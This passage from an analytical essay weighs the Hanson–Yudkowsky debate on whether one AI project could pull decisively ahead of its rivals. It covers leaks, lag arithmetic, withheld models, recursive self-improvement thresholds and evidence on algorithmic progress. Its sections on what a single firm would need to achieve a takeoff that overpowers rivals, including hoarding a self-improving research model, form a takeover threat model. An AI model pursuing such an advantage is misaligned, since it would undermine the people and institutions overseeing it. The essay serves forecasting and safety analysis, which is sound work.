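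Finally, gains spread through suppliers. When a chip designer such as Nvidia improves its products, every project that can buy them benefits. The designer also uses what it learns from one demanding customer in the chips it makes for others. Google designs its own chips but still depends on an outside manufacturer that also serves its rivals. Suppliers can slow the spread of a technology when they can't make enough of it. Mansfield gives the example of the Boeing 707, an early jet airliner.

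He also found that firms could be slow to use innovations they knew about. In coal, steel, railways and brewing, it generally took more than ten years after an important new technique was first used commercially for all the major American companies to start using it. Software is easier to install than industrial equipment, but Hanson's argument still requires rivals to adopt the leader's improvements, not just learn about them.

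### The price of secrecy

Hanson thinks a project that closed all these channels would lose too much. In his 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, he points to the revenue it would give up. In "Shared AI Wins", collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he adds that it would miss out on other people's improvements. He writes that new technologies first appear in many styles, as with early cars, some of which ran on steam. Developers then settle on a few standards, which let them share improvements. He says loners "who start all over from scratch rarely beat established groups" that share in this way.

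Secrecy can stop rivals from catching up, but it can also deprive a project of revenue it needs to grow. If rivals grow tenfold a year by selling and sharing, and a secretive project grows only fivefold, the project's size relative to theirs halves every year, however well it guards its discoveries.

Investors can replace some of the missing revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is probably the closest real company to Hanson's imaginary UberTool, because it planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025, but by October 2026 customers were paying Anthropic that much every two weeks.

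The other half of the dilemma is weaker, because a project that publishes nothing can still read everyone else's papers, download open-weight models and buy the latest chips. Mansfield found that firms with large research budgets tended to be quick to adopt technology that others had developed, and he suggested that doing research helps a firm see what is happening elsewhere. A secretive laboratory with good researchers would have the same advantage. But it would lose traded know-how, feedback from customers and the improvements that outsiders make to tools they use. If most leading projects were this secretive, each would also have less published work to learn from.

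Yudkowsky also objected that AI systems might be unable to share what they learn, even if they were willing to. Hanson quotes this objection and tries to answer it in "Shared AI Wins". If two AIs with different designs each see an apple for the first time, each will form its own concept of it, and they will in effect think in different languages. Yudkowsky observed that AI developers in 2008 hardly ever imported ready-made knowledge, because it was easier to let a new system learn everything again. An improvement in one AI might therefore be useless to another, and the AIs would not form an economy in which they traded skills. Hanson replied that visionaries always start with incompatible approaches, and that commercial software developers try much harder to share.

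The record favours Hanson on whether AI projects can learn from each other, although Yudkowsky was right that the parameters of one neural network are generally useless inside a network of another design. Language models of any design can read ordinary text, so they can pass on a good deal through it, which is why distillation works. Training methods also carry over between designs. And because many developers start from the same open-weight models, they can often use each other's changes directly.

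### How much a lag is worth

A leak helps followers only after a delay, and as in the cycle race, the same delay is worth more to the leader when everyone moves faster. Suppose the leader's ability, output or computing power grows by a factor of G each year, and a follower always reaches the same level τ years later. At time t the leader has A·G^t, where A is the starting level, and the follower has A·G^(t−τ). Dividing the first by the second gives

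leader's advantage = G^τ

| Growth per year | Lag of 1 month | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 times (about the world economy's rate) | 1.004 times | 1.02 times | 1.05 times |
| 3 times | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 3 times |
| 10 times | 1.2 times | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.8 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

A short lag before innovations leak to rivals is reassuring only while growth is moderate. If a leak took a year, like those Mansfield measured in the 1980s, an AI company growing tenfold a year would be ten times ahead by the time its rivals caught up to where it had been. Economists' evidence that innovations spread quickly comes from industries that grew slowly, so it can't be assumed to apply to a takeoff.

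A leader growing a thousandfold a year is ten times as large as a follower four months behind. Ten equally large followers with that lag would together match the leader, even before counting the rest of the world economy. To pull further ahead, the leader needs faster growth or a longer lag.

Followers can offset faster growth by copying faster. If growth rises from tenfold to a thousandfold a year, they must cut a four-month lag to about 40 days to keep the leader's advantage at 2.2 times. AI systems could plausibly speed up reading a paper, reproducing its results or training on another model's answers. They seem less likely to speed up hiring or building chip factories as much.

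The lag could also lengthen. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares leading developers, who keep raising their spending on training, with followers on a fixed budget. Better chips and algorithms help both, but the leaders also gain from their growing spending. If the shared improvements are worth a factor of three a year and the extra spending another factor of four, the leader advances twelvefold in a year. The follower needs about 2.3 years to advance that far, so it falls nearly seven months further behind every year.

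Whether a widening gap in computing matters depends on what people want the models for. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a fixed test, the follower eventually catches up because the leader runs out of room to improve. If the measure has no limit and grows reasonably regularly, the performance gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is training compute adjusted for better chips and algorithms. In their example, a programmer who wants short tasks done correctly will notice less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one, but the expensive model stays ahead for a programmer who wants to hand over ever longer tasks.

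Even a single test can make the gap look small or large. A leader at 99.9 per cent and a follower at 99 per cent have almost equal scores, but the follower makes ten times as many mistakes. Measures with no upper limit seem more relevant to the risk of a takeover, since an attacker or defender has to beat an opponent, not just reach a fixed standard. Fogelson and colleagues put performance at games among the measures on which the gap persists. Ordinary business probably includes plenty of work where performance has a ceiling, so followers could keep most of their customers and still be badly outmatched in a conflict.

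### Models that companies keep back

Hanson assumes that a project has to choose between selling its innovations and hiding them. An AI company can do both by selling an older model and using a better one itself. The older model earns revenue, while rivals can't buy the new one, query it or train on its outputs. This seems to be the most serious present-day challenge to his argument, because it requires neither a secret laboratory nor an improbable discovery.

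Anthropic did something like this in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. It gave access to about a dozen partners and some 40 other organisations so that they could repair important software first. Its own staff had been using an early version since late February. Anthropic continued to sell its earlier models during this time. A week after the announcement, OpenAI offered a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber to security specialists it had vetted. This restriction was less significant because the model was a variant of one OpenAI had already released, with fewer refusals on security work.

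If rivals can start copying a model only after its release, the time the company holds it back adds to the lag. Suppose copying takes four months and the company waits two months before release. The wait raises the company's lead from 2.2 times to 3.2 times at tenfold yearly growth, and from 10 times to 32 times at thousandfold growth. Measuring the lag from release dates leaves out the wait.

These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical case. Competitors do their own research and may also have unreleased models, in which case the public lag could overstate or understate the real one. The first partners to receive Mythos Preview included Google, which develops competing models. Every other laboratory also learned from the announcement that such abilities were within reach, and some of the most useful leaks are of this kind. A company that holds back its best product also gives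 up sales, which becomes expensive once a rival offers something similar.

About six weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement. At tenfold yearly growth, a six-week lag gives a company an advantage of a factor of 1.3, which is useful but nowhere near enough to overpower its rivals. At thousandfold growth, the same lag would give a factor of 2.2, as much as a four-month lag gives at tenfold growth.

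## When AI improves AI

Growth of a thousandfold a year would be far faster than anything the leading AI companies have managed. People who expect it usually count on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design an even better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Whether one would follow depends on how much each improvement adds to the next. A local takeoff also requires that feedback to stay inside one project.

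### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argues that improvements have almost never fed back into the process that produced them. When natural selection produces a better amoeba, for example, the selection process itself stays the same. Sex was an exception, because it let selection recombine the genes of two parents. Writing and science changed how people think but had only a shallow effect on the brain itself. An AI that could redesign itself down to its machine code would be different, because each improvement could make it better at finding more.

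He measures the strength of the feedback by k, a number borrowed from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in an AI's ability leads to a further gain of k per cent, then k² per cent, and so on. All the gains together come to 2 per cent if k is 0.5 and 10 per cent if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

A program can improve itself and still have a k close to zero. Yudkowsky's example is an optimising compiler, which translates a programmer's code into fast machine instructions. If it compiles its own code, it may become 50 per cent faster, but the faster compiler finds the same optimisations as before, so compiling itself again gains nothing.

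### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson's imaginary firm UberTool has tools that help improve one another, so it has this kind of feedback without any AI. Hanson accepts that such a set of tools may improve unusually fast for a time, but he thinks these bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

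Hanson compares UberTool to a real laboratory, Engelbart's, which seemed to have everything UberTool would need. But the lab's tools did not make its team radically more productive, even at improving those tools.

Yudkowsky's first explanation is that the tools helped with only a small part of the work. If Engelbart thought that dealing with the typewriter took ten times as much of the effort of writing as it does, an expected gain of 20 per cent shrinks to 2 per cent. Hanson asked him whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10 per cent more productive than one in the 1950s, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that a large gain would not matter unless it led to further gains.

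His second explanation is that the laboratory produced very little of the progress it used. If a firm creates 1 per cent of that progress and makes its own developers 50 per cent more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5 per cent. Engelbart could not improve the chips he bought from others or lower the price of his electricity. Yudkowsky concluded that a project has to do as much as possible of the work behind its growth in-house. This concedes a good deal to Hanson, because an AI laboratory that buys its chips and power and reads other people's papers has the same problem until its AI can replace those suppliers.

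### Hanson's two replies

Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, the great accelerations should have happened when that process changed. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, between 3.8 and 0.6 billion years ago, and found that perhaps two matched changes Yudkowsky considered fundamental, such as cells or sex. More recently, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry sped up growth by similar amounts, although Yudkowsky seemed to rank the arrival of humans far above the other two. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and writing did little to help grow crops. Scientific thinking had come and gone in many places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

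Yudkowsky said he had never meant to predict growth rates. Population and output can be poor measures of how fast designs improve. For example, a new breed of wolf that hunts 20 per cent better but uses 10 per cent more energy could leave the world with fewer wolves. Hanson then reasonably asked why the next such change should cause a speed-up if the earlier ones had not. Yudkowsky's defence left few ways of testing his theory. Hanson's own test was weak too, since it relied on a handful of events whose causes historians and biologists still dispute.

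The two men were closer on this point than their exchange suggests. In his blog post *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson doubts that any particular future technology will bring very lumpy innovations, but he makes an exception for meta-innovation, a change in the rate of innovation itself, which "seems to be very lumpy". He counts at least four bursts, each probably completed by one key step after others had prepared the way. If he is right, the fact that most innovations are small doesn't rule out a sudden acceleration in AI research.

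Hanson's other reply is that if every developer can use AI to improve AI, the feedback gives none of them an advantage. He told Yudkowsky that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. He also thought that competitors had stayed closer together in farming and industry than in the earliest history of life, mainly because information leaked more easily. This reply could be correct even if the acceleration were large, with k far above 1, but it requires rivals to have access to much the same feedback.

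### When acceleration sustains itself

Economists now have a more precise version of Yudkowsky's k. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard model of innovation. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers can increase A faster by working harder or by building on better existing algorithms. A higher A also makes AI systems more capable for the same training compute, and more capable systems contribute to the research.

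An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. Suppose that

- d is the elasticity of research output to existing algorithms, apart from any help from AI,
- c is the elasticity of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency, and
- r is the elasticity of research output to AI capability.

The total elasticity of research output to algorithmic efficiency is then

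E = d + c × r

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. This happens when E exceeds 1. If algorithms are 1 per cent better, the absolute improvement that researchers add in a given time must be more than 1 per cent larger for the growth rate to rise. When E is below 1, progress continues but its growth rate falls.

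If d is 0.4, c is 0.5 and r is 0.8, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.4 per cent to research output directly and another 0.4 per cent through AI, so E is 0.8. If r is 1.6 instead, E is 1.2. The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and all outside inputs stay fixed.

| Total elasticity E | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
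| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 81 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 46 months |

The first few years look fairly similar, so the difference would be hard to see in noisy data.

k equals c × r divided by 1 − d. It is the further percentage gain that each 1 per cent gain in efficiency eventually brings, and it is 0.67 in the first row and 1.33 in the last. Cunningham and colleagues note that d alone is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady progress in those industries has required ever more researchers. If AI companies keep adding staff and chips, fast progress is therefore not evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration.

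### Is AI research near the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calibration using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Past data suggest that an efficiency gain of roughly 15 per cent raises the index by one point. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so 1 per cent more effort eventually brings 1 per cent more efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if a one-point rise in the index makes research about 15 per cent more productive, since that is enough to eventually raise the index by another point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

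They estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a survey for the documentation of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly ninefold gain.

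Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answers were very likely too high. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, surveyed a wider group of technical workers and found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Engineers' productivity gains also overstate the effect on research as a whole, which needs computers as well as people.

But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. With a steady rise from zero, the latest point would have added about 17 per cent if the total gain was fourfold, which is slightly more than the threshold, and about 9 per cent if it was twofold.

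The threshold is just as uncertain. The estimate of threefold yearly growth in efficiency dates from 2024 and covers only the first stage of training. A 2026 estimate for the whole process is tenfold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the estimated gain. Faster growth in research effort would raise it again. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. That is the best reading of their numbers, but reasonable changes to the inputs reverse it.

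### What the companies measure

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

These findings are compatible. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would take 74 per cent as long and go 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to eliminate half of the work. Eliminating three-quarters would quadruple the pace, and eliminating nine-tenths would multiply it by ten. Each equal step in automation therefore adds more speed than the last, which is one reason to expect r to rise. The calculation could overstate the present gain, because people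 spend time on checking, or understate it, because cheap AI labour makes new experiments worthwhile.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's agents completed.

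Cunningham and colleagues collect several other company figures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared AI systems with human researchers at making research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months, which means it started at 1 per cent or less.

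All these numbers are rising quickly, but none is an elasticity. Lines of code measure activity, and a company may use a hundred times as much computing for a much smaller gain. Anthropic's finding about its overall pace is the closest to the quantity used in the model, and it suggests the benefits so far are modest.

### Does computing power limit the loop?

An AI researcher with a new idea usually has to train a model to test it. By one estimate, OpenAI used 10 per cent of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't go directly into a product. If good ideas could replace experiments, millions of AI researchers could make rapid progress on the computers that already exist. If not, most of them would have to wait for computing time. Two researchers tried to measure how far good ideas can replace experiments, but their results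 were inconclusive.

AI could also be good at improving only some parts of the process. If training had two stages that each used half of the computing, and AI cut the computing needed for one stage to a tenth, the total would fall from 100 units to 55 and efficiency would rise 1.8 times. Even if that stage needed no computing at all, efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can improve the other stage.

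A METR experiment fits this pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train in record time. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but got little further once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding more, at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, so it is only suggestive.

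Better algorithms may also need bigger computers to be useful, as past efficiency improvements often have. In an extreme version, capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. An AI with a fixed supply of compute might look for different algorithms.

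That reply is plausible but untested, and a small project would rely heavily on it. A large company can instead overcome the limit by buying more chips, since more capable models earn more revenue to pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a later version of their model, where the revenue can be a single firm's. The loop could sustain an acceleration even if algorithms improved slowly, although building data centres takes longer than changing software.

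The loop could also be narrow, speeding up only the abilities that AI research uses, such as programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. Such a project might become extremely good at breaking into computers but still be unable to run a factory. It would not meet Hanson's condition of beating its rivals in nearly all the areas that matter, though it could still be dangerous.

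### How long each round takes

In the table's E = 1.2 row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after 7.7 years, which nobody expects to happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that even a finite process is unlikely to follow such a curve for long, because the standard equations treat feedback as instantaneous. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time.

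He illustrates it with an old example about computer chips. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the chips they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because a factory has to make the chips. The first four doublings take 45 months, and after that chip speed doubles every three months. It grows sixteenfold a year, which is extremely fast, but the growth rate no longer increases.

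Ord proves that a quantity can reach infinity in a finite time only if successive rounds of improvement shorten fast enough for their durations to have a finite sum. Larger gains per round do not help if there is any minimum time per round, and he thinks such a minimum is likely. An AI can rewrite some of the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes the model good at research, and improvements to training take months.

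A measured elasticity above 1 would therefore be evidence of an explosion but could not confirm one, since the loop might soon weaken or reach its minimum time. An elasticity below 1 could not rule one out either. Ord recommends also tracking generation times, and suggests that governments might require companies to report them. He warns against taking too much comfort from the limits, because if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress even with no further acceleration.

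### One firm's loop or everyone's

The AI industry could pass the threshold without any single company pulling ahead of the others. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, A can represent the algorithms of the whole world or of one firm, but the equations don't include rivals who learn from each other. Yudkowsky's explanation of why Engelbart failed addresses this omission.

Suppose one firm makes a discovery that raises its efficiency by 1 per cent, and that k is the further gain that would follow if everybody had the discovery. The firm's own research produces only a share h of the progress it uses, so a private discovery leads to a further gain of h × k. If it can keep only a share s of its new discoveries from rivals, its lead grows by h × s × k. The whole industry accelerates when k exceeds 1, but the firm's lead feeds on itself only when

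h × s × k > 1

If k is 1.33, as in the last row of the table, and a firm produces 60 per cent of the progress it uses and keeps 80 per cent of its discoveries secret, the product of the three numbers is 0.64. An initial lead of 1 per cent would grow to about 2.8 per cent and stop there, while the industry as a whole went on accelerating. For its lead to keep growing, even a firm with perfect secrecy would have to produce more than 75 per cent of the progress it used. For Yudkowsky's firm, which produces 1 per cent, k would have to be above 100.

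This arithmetic supports Hanson, but it assumes that discoveries leak immediately. If a discovery takes four months to reach rivals, the leader can build on it until then. With a generation time of four months, the leader completes one round before the leak. With a generation time of two weeks, it completes eight, and at 10 per cent per round it more than doubles its efficiency. Ord also expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, because the same delay leaves the rival further behind when growth is faster. Feedback that everyone shares can therefore still help the leader, unless copying speeds up along with research.

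For the loop of AI improving AI to stay within one firm, the firm has to keep the model that does the research private, since rivals who can rent it can use it for their own research. It also has to keep the model's discoveries private, including the results of failed experiments. And it needs computing power that competitors cannot match by spending more. If it depends on outside income to pay for this, it has to sell older models and keep the best one for itself.

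Automation could make some of these conditions easier to meet, because competitors can't hire away a model as they can a researcher, and because the more research AI does, the fewer people need to know how it works. But a thief who copies the model's parameters gets much of the research capacity at once and needs only enough computers to run the model.

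## Whether deep learning advanced in jumps

A company could also pull ahead without automating its research if it made one large enough discovery. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, has dominated AI since about 2012, so its history shows how often such discoveries happen. The answer depends on whether one measures progress by ideas, compute saved, test scores or money earned.

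### The arrival of reasoning models

AI companies train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four measures to compare progress before and after reasoning models appeared. Three of them are Epoch's own Capabilities Index, a set of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. On all three, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast as before. On the fourth, an index built from the programming test WeirdML, a single straight line fitted the whole period best.

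WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies had not focused their training on such conditions, which may explain why WeirdML showed no speed-up. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, so it could easily have missed one. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and their speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work.

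Revenue shows little sign of a jump either. Anthropic's revenue kept growing roughly tenfold a year through 2024 and 2025. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one company and because customers take time to find uses for a better model, so revenue can grow steadily even if capability jumps.

It is also unclear how many ideas to count, because over the same few months companies did more trial-and-error training, let models use more computation for each answer, and got them to write out their reasoning.

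### An estimate from published models

Compute saved is a better measure of innovation than revenue, because a better algorithm lets developers reach the same performance with less training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the savings from about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They used each model's error in predicting standard samples of English text, and fitted an equation of the form

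L = (A/N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

L is the error, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, Y the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The other letters are constants. The exponential terms make the error fall every year even if N and D stay the same. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

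The equation assumes that algorithmic progress is steady and equally useful at every scale. But the largest models were usually also the newest, so if some method helped large models most, the equation would count the extra gain as progress over time. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents α and β could differ or change over time. These versions predicted the results of other models nearly as well, so they could not tell from the data how the progress had come about.

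### Testing the innovations one by one

The earlier estimate implied that algorithmic progress had produced a saving of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find out which innovations were responsible.

Researchers began with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same error. The components included the method of representing word order, the rules for adjusting the network's parameters, and normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range. Most of the modern versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

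Before transformers, language researchers often used LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, which read a text in order and carry forward a fixed-size summary. A transformer can compare each word directly with all the earlier ones. At small scale, a transformer with every modern component needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, so the improvements partly overlap.

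For innovations that Gundlach and colleagues could not test, published estimates suggested further gains of a factor of two for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, about three for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Even with these, the total gain was a factor of about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Innovations that pay more at larger scale

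The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, with up to 29 million parameters. After subtracting an estimate of the error that no model can avoid, they found that the rest falls as a power of training compute C. It follows a·C^(−α) for transformers and b·C^(−β) for LSTMs, and α is larger than β. Setting the two errors equal gives the factor by which a transformer needs less compute than an LSTM that uses C:

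f(C) = (b/a)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α)

Because α exceeds β, the saving grows with compute. In the experiments, it rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target error fell. The fitted curves imply a saving of about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer.

The other scale-dependent innovation was a new balance between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. With 100 times as much compute, a developer who followed their rule would make the model about 29 times as large and use 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so each would grow tenfold in this example. The two rules are about equally efficient for small models, but the older one wastes more compute as models grow.

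Gundlach and colleagues extended both results to 1.3 × 10²² calculations, their figure for 2023.

| Change | Compute saving at 2023 levels | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Rebalancing size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes in the estimate | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

They compare the savings by their logarithms because savings multiply. On this scale, a hundredfold saving counts twice as much as a tenfold one. The transformer and the rebalancing together account for 88 per cent of the total.

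The figure depends on a long extrapolation. At the usual twenty tokens of text per parameter, training a model with 29 million parameters takes about 10¹⁷ calculations. The 2023 amount is over 100,000 times larger. Over that range, a 25% error in the difference between the two exponents would change the transformer's saving nearly threefold. The two innovations still accounted for most of the total when the researchers varied the difference by that much. But LSTMs might have done better with more careful tuning at large scale, and nobody is sure what balance of model size and data developers actually used before 2022.

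Measuring compute saved also misses some benefits of small innovations, such as making training more stable or faster without reducing the number of calculations. Hanson could fairly say that the measure leaves out much of the incremental work he has in mind. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models. By another estimate, these were worth about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

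### Large ideas with gradual gains

The two studies disagree more about the causes of progress than about its amount. A 3,360-fold saving over eleven years means that the compute needed halved about every eleven months, which is within Ho and colleagues' range. But Ho and colleagues attributed the savings to time, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of them to growing compute. Small innovations, better data or errors in the extrapolation could explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap.

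Under the second explanation, progress measured against LSTMs could follow a smooth exponential trend even in years when nobody had a new idea. Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If developers used that growth only to build larger mixture-of-experts transformers, these models' advantage over LSTMs would grow by 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers would stay at a factor of two.

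This evidence partly supports each side of the 2008 debate. Two ideas account for most of the measured gain, so the ideas were lumpy, as Yudkowsky expected. But developers realized the gain gradually, as they could afford more compute. A small project that discovered the transformer would have gained a factor of about eight, which is far too little for a local takeoff.

How lumpy the ideas look also depends on how one groups them. Researchers began adding attention, the transformer's central mechanism, to older networks around 2014. The experiments replaced the whole architecture at once, so they can't show how much each part contributed. The rebalancing is hardly a deep insight into intelligence, since it corrected a rule that OpenAI had published two years earlier.

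An innovation that looks modest in a small test may be very valuable in a large one, and some might even make small models worse while improving large ones. A company could therefore still come across a large gain that nobody had predicted, though finding it would take a great deal of compute.

### Record scores on a capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides another way to check for jumps. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, models score highly by doing well on difficult tests, and a test counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. The table lists every record from GPT-4 onwards in the data Epoch AI used in September 2026.

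| Model | Release | Score | Gain on previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
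| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

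The first two reasoning models to set records, o1-mini and o1, accounted for 35 per cent of the total gain. The other fifteen gains averaged 1.6 points, and several were smaller than the index's margin of error.

Even the two large steps were small by historical standards. Models without reasoning had been improving by about 6 points a year, and o1-mini scored about 4 points above their trend line, or roughly eight months ahead. By December 2024, o1 was about 1.3 years ahead of the trend. By comparison, AI Impacts found ten events in the history of technology that each caused a jump of more than a century's progress. If a 15 per cent gain in efficiency raises the index by one point, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the o1-mini step was worth about 2.5 times more efficiency.

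The faster pace that followed matters more. Epoch AI puts it at 14 points a year for reasoning models, and the record scores have stayed close to a straight line. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The date is probably that early because the method requires the old and new trend lines to meet. The newer analysis allows a gap between the lines and finds a jump of nearly five points in September 2024. Extended backwards, its two lines would cross in early 2024. The same scores can therefore look like a bend or a jump, depending on the curves fitted to them. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break.

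A straight line on this index doesn't prove that ability grows steadily, because general capability has no natural unit, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues. The essay compares the index to IQ, where a 15-point gain need not mean the same thing at different levels. It suggests that the 2024 acceleration, which appears in both the index and METR's time horizons, could come from a flaw common to both measures. The index is good for dating changes in the trend but poor for measuring how much more powerful a model has become.

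The trend may have changed again at Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026, using data that included unreleased models, that the pace of progress there had about doubled. METR reportedly added that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Outsiders can't check the estimate, so it is a weak basis for concluding that there is a new trend, but records based on released models would be slow to show one.

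### Christiano's third position

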